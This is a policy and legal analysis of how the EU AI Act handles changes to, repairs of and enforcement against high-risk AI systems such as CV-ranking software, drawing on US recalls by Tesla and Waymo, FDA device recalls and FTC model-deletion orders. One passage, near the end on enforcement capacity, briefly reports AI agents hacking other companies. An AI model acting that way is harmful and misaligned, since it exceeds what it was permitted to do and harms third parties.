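CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, examines when a change to an AI system counts as substantial. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Schnurr notes that the definition covers changes in either direction. He also describes the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, under which software updates and repairs to other products can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. As a rule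 of thumb, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and calls for new protective measures.

By that rule, a repair that only reduces risk would not be substantial. Annex VII somewhat supports this reading. When a provider plans a change that could affect compliance, the notified body may decide that a supplement to the existing certificate is enough. Supplements would have little use if the legislators had wanted a full assessment after every such change. However, the *Blue Guide* is not binding, and no court has settled the question for AI.

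The narrower reading saves the vendor some of the work of a new assessment, but the vendor must first establish that the repair only reduces risk. Suppose it retrains the system, and the share of qualified women wrongly left off the shortlist falls from 18% to 13%. The share for qualified applicants over 50 might rise from 14% to 20%. The vendor will not know unless it repeats its tests for every group, which is a large part of the work of a new assessment.

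CERRE's main example is also a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants, here for entry-level shop jobs. Schnurr thinks the retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it started using the system to decide on promotions, fed in attendance records and added video analysis. He then describes smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial modifications. Three of them resemble repairs a vendor or retailer might make to a biased system.

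The first change, and the easiest to plan for, is routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. The vendor can describe the retraining in its original documentation, together with the tests each new version must pass and the largest error gap allowed. Retraining that stays within those limits is not a substantial modification. The vendor could plan for repairs in the same way by specifying what it will do if monitoring reveals a gap above a certain size. If the plan mentions only new data and the vendor removes half the model's features, that change probably falls outside the plan.

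Changing the scoring weights can also be a substantial modification. The retailer's HR department might use the vendor's settings to give some qualifications more weight and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who is shortlisted without changing any code or training data. If the vendor tested the system across the whole range of available settings, it foresaw the change. If it tested only the default settings, the retailer may have made a substantial modification without realising it, in which case it would take on the provider's duties. A retailer that suspects bias is therefore safer asking the vendor for a repair than adjusting the weights until the results look fair.

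The hardest change to plan for is when the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underlying its system with a newer version and accuracy changes significantly. According to Schnurr, whether this requires a new assessment depends on what the original assessment anticipated. The Act requires a "detailed description" of planned changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant, and a vendor can hardly describe in detail a model that did not exist at the time. A general statement that it may change models should not be enough. In most cases, replacing the model should lead to a new assessment, even if the newer model is more accurate overall, because it may make mistakes about different people.

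Some repairs alter the intended purpose instead. If the system works well for shop assistants but badly for managers, the vendor could restrict it to shop assistants. On a literal reading, this restriction is a substantial modification, although it removes a risk and adds none. That result is hard to justify, which is a good reason to prefer a test based on risk.

Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risks. The vendor clearly changes the system if it removes the screen on which the recruiter can reject a ranking. If the retailer halves the time recruiters have for each list, that may affect applicants just as much, but the software stays the same. Since the definition covers only "a change to an AI system", the retailer's decision probably does not lead to a new assessment.

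### Whether reassessment discourages repair

Schnurr warns that an overly broad definition could deter providers and deployers from improving their systems, and he recommends excluding routine updates from it. Companies that update software frequently would benefit from this recommendation. CERRE produced the paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although Schnurr states that the views are his own.

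The prospect of a new conformity assessment should do little to deter a provider from repairing a non-conforming system, because Article 20 requires the provider to act whether or not the repair leads to one. A new assessment is also less burdensome than the term suggests. According to the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change does not affect. A provider that assesses its own system also has no queue to join and no fee to pay. The provider of a biometric system, however, may have to wait for a notified body, and may have to keep the system switched off in the meantime.

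The deterrent is stronger where the provider has a choice. A provider whose system meets the minimum requirements may decide against an update that would make it fairer, and one whose system is faulty may prefer a narrow patch to a thorough redesign.

The incentive to leave a shortcoming uncorrected is strongest for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, so a vendor that redesigns one to remove a bias may bring it under the whole Act. The vendor could save money by leaving the bias alone, but would still risk claims under discrimination law.

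Excluding all routine updates also carries a risk, because a vendor could make twenty small changes, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different system that nobody has assessed. Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. The check seems worth the extra burden for hiring tools, which no outsider assesses in the first place.

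He also proposes that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on the subject. Until they are final, the self-assessing vendor decides whether its repair was substantial.

### When one repair breaks another system

All these rules apply to one system at a time. CERRE's second example is a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days. The second uses that estimate to advise on doses of anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff if a patient deteriorates, with a more sensitive threshold for those the first system rated high-risk. The fourth helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on the third system's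 output.

The vendor of the risk-scoring system then retunes it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had described such updates in advance, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old scores. Suppose the update moves a patient from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. The ward system now alerts a nurse only after a larger change in the patient's vital signs. The new score may be correct, but the ward system's vendor chose that threshold for patients whom the old version rated low-risk. The ward system can therefore become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

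Responsibility is hard to assign. If the ward system is no longer accurate enough to comply, its vendor must correct it under Article 20, but may not know that the scores have changed. The vendor of the risk-scoring system must monitor how its product interacts with other AI systems "where relevant", but may not know which systems the hospital has connected. The hospital can see all four systems and must suspend any that may present a risk, but it would need to recognise that a late alert on the ward resulted from an update to a different product.

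Schnurr finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should notify each other of changes. Article 25(4) requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the systems and components it uses in its own system. It is doubtful that this covers two vendors whose products only the hospital has connected. The reporting duty in Article 73 might not reveal the problem either. If a patient dies after a late alert and the ward system is a medical device, the vendor reports the death under medical device law, because Article 73 requires reports on such devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

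Reversing the update would restore the ward system's reliability but make the risk scores less accurate for elderly patients again. It would be better for the hospital to delay the update until the other vendors have retested their systems with the new scores. It can do so only if the first vendor announces the update in advance and the hospital knows which systems depend on the scores.

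## What market surveillance authorities can order

Providers and deployers must act on a faulty system without waiting for an order. If they do too little, or deny that anything is wrong, a market surveillance authority can order them to act. The authority can have a system recalled throughout its own country, and other member states may then have to restrict the system too.

### Which authority is responsible

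For most high-risk systems, including CV-ranking software, each member state chooses the authority. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the provision on market surveillance, makes exceptions for fields that already have a regulator:

- For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, it is the authority that already supervises the product. If the product's own law has an equivalent procedure for dealing with dangerous products, that procedure replaces the AI Act's.
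- For systems directly connected with the services of banks and other regulated financial institutions, it is the financial supervisor.
- For AI used in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, it is the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.
- For systems used by the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The boundaries between authorities are not always clear. Suppose a bank buys the CV-ranking system to hire cashiers. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, a legal commentary on Article 74, note that a recital seems to put the financial supervisor in charge of every AI system a bank uses. The article itself limits the supervisor's role to systems directly connected with financial services. An article takes precedence over a recital, and hiring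 cashiers is not a financial service, so the bank should answer to the same authority as the retailer.

### The procedure for systems that present a risk

The main procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 79*. It also relies on Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general regulation on market surveillance, which gives companies a right to be heard. The steps are:

1. Suspicion. The authority must open an evaluation once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk.
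2. Evaluation. The authority checks the system against all the Act's requirements and obligations, with particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at stake, it works with the national body that protects them. The evaluation has no deadline.
3. Hearing. Before issuing an order, the authority gives the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.
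4. Order. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A shorter limit in the product's own law takes precedence.
5. National measures. If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority itself restricts or bans the system on the national market, withdraws it or recalls it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states.
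6. Objections. The Commission and the other authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice.

Suppose an authority concludes in early 2029 that the CV-ranking system marks down women because of flawed training data. It sends the vendor a draft order on Monday 19 February, and the vendor has until 5 March to respond. The authority issues the order on 6 March, so the vendor must comply by 27 March. If the vendor does nothing, the authority can ban the system on 28 March, just over five weeks after the draft. The period for objections then runs until 28 June.

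Fifteen working days is enough to correct a wrong accuracy figure in the instructions, but it is very little time to retrain a model, retest it for every group and, if the change is substantial, repeat the conformity assessment. Article 79 does not provide for extending the deadline, so a vendor with a serious data problem will usually have to disable or withdraw the system before repairing it.

The authority can ban a system only from its national market, but a vendor that receives the order must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If the authority considers that the problem extends beyond its own country, it must tell the Commission and the other member states about the order straight away, without waiting to see whether the vendor complies.

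### When authorities disagree

If nobody objects in time, the national measure counts as justified and the other authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions on their own markets. An authority too busy to examine the case accepts the result by default. The rule lets one well-staffed authority protect applicants across the EU, but it can also spread a mistaken ban.

If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the operator and the authority that took the measure, then decides. Under *Article 81* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it has six months from the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. In the example, the Commission would have to decide by 28 September 2029, which would leave it three months if the objection came on the last possible day.

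If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must restrict the system, for example by having it withdrawn. If the Commission rejects the measure, the authority must lift it. Article 81 does not suspend the measure while the Commission decides, so a retailer could be barred from using a system that a competitor across the border still uses.

A provider may also have followed a harmonised standard that was inadequate. The Commission then opens the EU's procedure for objections to standards, which can end the presumption of conformity for every provider that relied on that standard.

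### How the other procedures differ

The Act has separate procedures for misclassified systems, compliant systems that still present a risk, and formal defects. None of them has the 15-day limit.

| Finding | What the authority orders | Role of the Commission and other states |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant system, after suspicion of a risk (Article 79) | Correction, withdrawal or recall | They can object to national measures, and the Commission settles disputes |
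| Misclassified system (Article 80) | Compliance with the high-risk rules, and corrective action | The authority informs them if the system is in use abroad; the Article 79 steps follow if the provider does not act |
| Compliant system that presents a risk (Article 82) | Removal of the risk | The member state informs them immediately, and the Commission reviews every case |
| Formal defect (Article 83) | Correction of the defect | None specified |

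An order under Article 80 can require far more work than other orders. A vendor that wrongly treated its system as exempt may have no risk management, complete technical file or conformity assessment, and would have to put all three in place. If it misses the authority's deadline, it faces a fine even if the original mistake was honest.

Under Article 82, the Commission reviews the national measure even if no member state objects, and it can propose a different one. This closer scrutiny makes sense because the vendor has followed the rules and the authority is in effect adding a requirement for one product. But the Commission has no deadline for its decision, so the vendor could wait a long time to learn whether the measure will stand.

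If a formal defect, such as an unsigned declaration of conformity, persists after the deadline, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or ensure that it is withdrawn or recalled.

### A breach with no proven risk

Suppose an authority's routine check of the vendor's technical file shows that the CV-ranking system does not log part of its operation. This breaches Article 12, but nothing suggests that any applicant has been harmed. The fault is not on Article 83's list of formal defects, and Article 79 applies only if the authority has reason to suspect a risk.

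Under Article 79, the authority must suspect a risk to open an evaluation, but it must then order a correction if it finds that the system does not comply, even if it finds no risk. If it had opened the evaluation because it suspected bias, found none, and discovered the missing logs along the way, it could still order the vendor to repair them. The gap is limited to cases such as the routine check, where the authority never suspected a risk.

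Article 74 of the AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to all AI systems the Act covers. Article 16 of the regulation requires authorities to act if a product could endanger its users' health or safety, or if it does not conform to EU product law. The second ground applies even if the product poses no risk. The authority must then order "appropriate and proportionate" corrective action and set a deadline. If the operator fails to comply, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled.

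The vendor could object that the general regulation gives way to more specific rules with the same objective, and that Articles 79 to 83 are a complete set of such rules. On this view, the legislators deliberately left harmless breaches to the provider. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou argue instead that the general regulation applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule, and that the Act has none for this case. Recital 156 supports their reading, since under it the general system of market surveillance should apply "in its entirety".

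The Digital Omnibus also supports applying Article 16 of the general regulation to AI systems. In Osborne Clarke's text, the new Article 75c lets the Commission's AI Office impose daily penalties on companies that ignore corrective action ordered under Article 16, which would be pointless if that article did not apply to AI systems. The vendor's reading would also let an authority demand a missing CE marking but not missing logs, even though logs are far more useful for investigating a rejected application.

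The authority can therefore very probably order the repair, although no court has confirmed this. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had referred a question on the general regulation to the Court of Justice, even though the regulation had applied since July 2021. The order must be proportionate, so the authority should normally ask for working logs before it considers a recall. The effect abroad is also weaker, because other authorities must presume that the system does not comply but can reach a different conclusion after their own investigation.

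### How an authority investigates

Under the general regulation, authorities can demand documents, carry out unannounced inspections, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the Act also lets them inspect and obtain samples "remotely". The Act does not explain the term, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think it allows an authority to investigate an operator in another country without travelling there.

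These powers could work well for hiring software. An authority could open an account in the name of an invented shop and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the system consistently ranked the men higher, the authority would have evidence of bias without relying on the vendor's own tests. The vendor would also have no chance to prepare for the inspection.

Providers must also give authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where relevant and necessary. Critics quoted by Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou warned during the legislative process that the data might no longer exist. They also warned that keeping it could conflict with data protection law, which generally limits organisations to the personal data they need, and the final Act did not resolve that conflict.

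An authority can access source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. For a machine-learning system, the code may reveal little. It shows how the vendor trained the model, but a ranking depends heavily on the numerical parameters the model learned from data. Tests with realistic CVs are likely to be more informative.

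If the vendor built its system on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor may lack some of the information the authority needs. If the authority cannot get that information despite all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

Under Article 18 of the general regulation, the authority must state the exact grounds for its order and tell the company under investigation how to challenge the order and by when. If urgency prevents a hearing beforehand, the authority must hold one as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. Authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so an applicant may never see the test results that led to a recall.

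### Fines

An authority can fine a company as well as ordering it to correct the system. Article 99 sets three ceilings, each a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Most duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

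The higher of the two figures normally applies, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains for the transparency rules. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower one applies. A vendor with 60 employees and a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 for breaching its duties as a provider, while one with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million.

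The actual fine depends on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated. A vendor that promptly reports and fixes a bias should pay less than one that hides it. Fines do not go to the rejected applicants.

Retailers can face fines too, because the middle tier of fines covers the deployer's duties in Article 26, including those on oversight staff. A retailer that leaves the ranked lists to an untrained recruiter could face a fine even if the software has no faults. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council that did the same might not face one.

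### Systems the AI Office supervises

The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor for two categories of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This category excludes AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Employment systems are not excluded, so the Office would supervise a chatbot maker that sold a CV-ranking system based on its own model.

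The second group consists of AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, from the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026). ChatGPT also runs on its maker's own models, so it should belong to both groups.

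For these systems, the Office has the powers of a national authority and several more. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. It can fine a company for any breach of the Act, including breaches that Article 99 does not list under the middle ceiling. To enforce its orders, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, and name the companies involved.

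This arrangement avoids 27 separate investigations into the same chatbot. It also requires a national authority that suspects a breach by the provider to ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. During that time, a biased system could keep ranking applicants.

The Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If the retailer buys its ranking system from the chatbot's maker, the Office supervises the maker and the national authority supervises the retailer. This could make failures of human oversight harder to investigate, because each regulator would have evidence from only one company unless the regulators shared it. The Act requires them to cooperate, but they have yet to do so in a high-risk case.

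### Which powers apply now

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The investigative powers and the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 formally apply from that date, and the general rules on fines have applied since August 2025. But the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so authorities cannot order a provider to meet them or fine it for failing to.

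For now, authorities can use these powers mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that does not identify itself as AI. In recruitment, the most relevant ban is on inferring emotions in the workplace. If the vendor's product scored applicants' emotions in video interviews, an authority could probably already act.

A market surveillance authority could do very little under the AI Act about a CV-ranking system that marks down women. Recital 156 suggests that authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk, whether or not it is classed as high-risk. But an order under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, and the rules on data and bias do not apply yet. An order under Article 82 does not require a breach, but it can cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply yet either. Until December 2027,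 job applicants have to rely on other laws.

### Capacity in late 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and many were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that some had not formally completed their designations a week before the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, and marked the last three as awaiting a final national decision. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate an authority.

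The position had improved by September 2026. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Bulgaria was the only member state whose arrangements it classed as undefined. Some of the bodies it found in national law were still missing from the Commission's lists, so those lists probably understate states' progress.

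About two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. This saves them from building a new institution, but not every regulator knows much about discrimination in hiring. Italy's contact point is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is its consumer protection centre and Lithuania's is its communications regulator. If bodies like these have to judge a CV-ranking system, they will need help from equality bodies. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that data protection authorities can supervise AI systems without more resources, because they already struggle to enforce data protection law.

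A designated authority may still have too few staff to test a system. The most specific staff figures available are for the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates general-purpose models, and a *New York Times* article summarised by Uuk puts the Office's AI safety unit at about 40. These people work mainly on the most advanced models, so the figures reveal little about who will check hiring software, but they suggest that the Office will need more staff before it takes on high-risk systems in December 2027.

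Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also criticised the pace of enforcement, saying in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies, so his complaint was about advanced models. The *New York Times* made the broader criticism that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act.

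Authorities have had no cases involving high-risk systems yet, so it is too early to judge how they will handle them. The postponement gives them until December 2027 to hire people who can test a ranking model. At a meeting in November 2026, member states compared their early experience of market surveillance (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission must report on the authorities' money, equipment and staff by 2 August 2028, eight months after the rules for hiring software start to apply.

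## Whether repairing a system is enough, judged by past recalls

The provider of a faulty high-risk AI system will usually want to repair it while customers keep using it. The AI Act allows this where repair is enough, but nobody has yet applied the rule to a high-risk system. The best evidence on whether repair works comes from the United States, where regulators have dealt for several years with faulty AI in cars, medical devices and shops.

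Americans use "recall" for any formal campaign to remedy a defect. Many US recalls consist only of a software update, which under the AI Act would count as bringing the system into conformity.

### The case for repair

A provider can correct software almost everywhere at once. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to change the software of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of them had the update, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Physical repairs take much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170* (2026) covers 46,096 Teslas with an exterior trim panel that can come off while the car is moving. Tesla had repaired only 46% of them about six months after it began to notify owners.

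Repair also lets people keep a useful system. Waymo says its driverless taxis have a serious-crash rate 95% lower than that of human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If that is right, taking every car off the road because of one fault could cause more injuries than it prevents. Similarly, recruiters working without the CV-ranking system may be slower and no fairer. EU authorities must act proportionately, so they should not order a recall if a repair would solve the problem just as well.

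All this depends on the repair working. Tesla's 98.8% is the share of vehicles that received the new software, and it does not show that their drivers are safer. The company that made the mistake usually also designs and tests the repair, and it may misjudge the cause.

Some faults cannot be patched. If the model has learned a bias from past hiring decisions, the vendor needs better data and a new model. If the system's purpose is unlawful, as it probably is for software that scores applicants' emotions in video interviews, a more accurate version would be unlawful too.

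### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, much like the overseer of a high-risk AI system. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Because the software did too little to keep drivers attentive, this recall is the closest precedent for a system that breaches Article 14 on human oversight.

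NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in Tesla's update:

- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models;
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention;
- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably and the driver realises that Autopilot is off.

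In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after finding 20 crashes involving cars that already had it. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The single-pull option addresses that situation, but Tesla had left it off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers who turned it on could easily turn it off again, even while driving.

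NHTSA also covered the camera that watches the driver and tested when the warnings began. It found no difference between cars with the update and cars without it.

The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because a partial fix can prevent many crashes but not all. NHTSA would have to compare crash rates before and after the update, so it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without it. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human drivers. NHTSA's test of the warnings is stronger evidence of failure, because that part of the repair made no measurable difference under the conditions tested.

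NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion as of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. Drivers have been able to use Autopilot throughout. An authority that lets people keep using a repaired system while it checks the repair can evidently take years to finish.

Tesla's other updates have had mixed results. In March 2026 NHTSA intensified an investigation into how Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system, performs in poor visibility. Tesla had already updated the function that detects when camera visibility is poor, and NHTSA (2026) planned to examine that update along with six more incidents. The update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes in the original investigation, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

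By contrast, repairing a system by trial and error is easier to accept when its mistakes rarely hurt anyone. NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's feature for moving a parked car remotely after six software updates improved how it detects obstacles and recognizes when cameras are blocked (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, quotes NHTSA's reasons as "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", and adds that the regulator did not rule out a defect.

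### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its cars and can update or restrict all of them itself, much like a vendor that hosts a CV-ranking system on its own servers. It has done so several times, and two of its repairs were followed by more incidents of the kind they were meant to prevent.

US traffic rules require drivers to stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so it sometimes wrongly calculated that the stopped car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,067 vehicles. Because a company can easily update software everywhere, updates had spread both the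 fault and the repair.

In October, Waymo's engineers identified why its cars were illegally passing school buses. The company validated its own correction and installed it in every affected car by 17 November, before filing the formal recall in December. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced updates. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving or leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026.

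In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported that the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), so the original repair was probably not enough. Waymo responds that it has not been fined over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, although police can fine the company only for violations that someone notices.

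The freeway recalls were similar. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in at least 13 incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving twice, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The report describes reviews by Waymo's safety committees but mentions no outside test of the repair before the cars returned.

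Rivers reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the "recurring incursions" into construction zones an imminent hazard and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban also covers freeway testing, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

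Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One followed a collision and concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic. Waymo had finished that repair on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no repair yet. Waymo is keeping all 4,488 cars it covers off freeways for now.

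The autumn incidents show that Waymo allowed its cars back onto freeways before it had solved the wider problem of closed lanes. The June update may still have helped, since these incidents may have a different cause from those in spring. Restricting the cars to other roads is a better response than a quick patch or a complete shutdown, because it removes the risk on freeways and lets passengers keep using the taxis in the city.

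Waymo's failures were also easy to see. Construction workers notice a car in a closed lane, and a school district can count the cars that pass its buses. Rejected job applicants cannot see how the vendor's CV-ranking system ranked everyone else. If the vendor's repair failed in the same way, the failure might continue unreported for years.

### AI medical devices

The car recalls involve only two companies, but medical devices offer a larger sample. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most were cleared through 510(k), a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, without having to test the new device prospectively on patients.

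*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 AI devices and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from the FDA's decision to the recall was 1.2 years. Of the 43 recalled devices, 13 (about 30%) had a reported clinical performance study. An evaluation cited in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that about half of AI devices in general had a reported study of this kind.

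These figures suggest that devices with less clinical testing are more likely to need a recall, but they do not prove it, because 43 is a small number and the tested devices may differ from the others in other ways that affect recalls. A fault is also more likely to be found in a device used in hundreds of hospitals than in one that hardly anyone uses. The low overall recall rate therefore does not mean that 95% of the devices work well.

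A further study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the FDA's list of cleared AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. It sorted the causes into five groups:

- diagnostic or measurement errors;
- delayed or lost functions;
- physical hazards;
- biochemical hazards;
- changes after the device went on sale.

Manufacturers supplied these causes, so a company that misunderstands a fault in its product could record the wrong cause and repair the wrong thing.

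Software updates can correct many measurement errors. But if nobody tested a device properly on patients, correcting one error still leaves doctors without good evidence that the device works. The vendor of the CV-ranking system could have the same problem. If its original tests were too weak to detect a bias against older applicants, it could fix the bias against women, repeat the tests and still miss the age bias.

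### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sometimes gone further than repair or withdrawal and made companies destroy their models. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with unlawfully collected data. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

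Previously, the FTC had often let companies keep what they had built. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) recounts that when the FTC took action against Google and YouTube over children's data, they could keep the algorithms trained on that data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe an earlier exception, the 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

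The FTC's case against Rite Aid is closer to the AI Act's concerns because it involved discrimination. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the photos and videos and any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. The order extended deletion to third parties, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *FTC's Rite Aid Order*.

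Deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from a model built with data it had no right to use, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*. Repairing the model doesn't achieve this, because the company would still benefit from that data even if the model were perfectly accurate.

Deletion is less suitable when the data are lawful but the system performs badly. The article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that a remedy should respond to the harm, and that regulators should consider its effects throughout the supply chain. If the vendor had to delete its ranking model, every retailer would lose it, including those that used it only for jobs where it worked well. The vendor could then train a new model on the same biased hiring decisions and reproduce the fault. Deletion could also destroy evidence that rejected applicants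 need for their claims.

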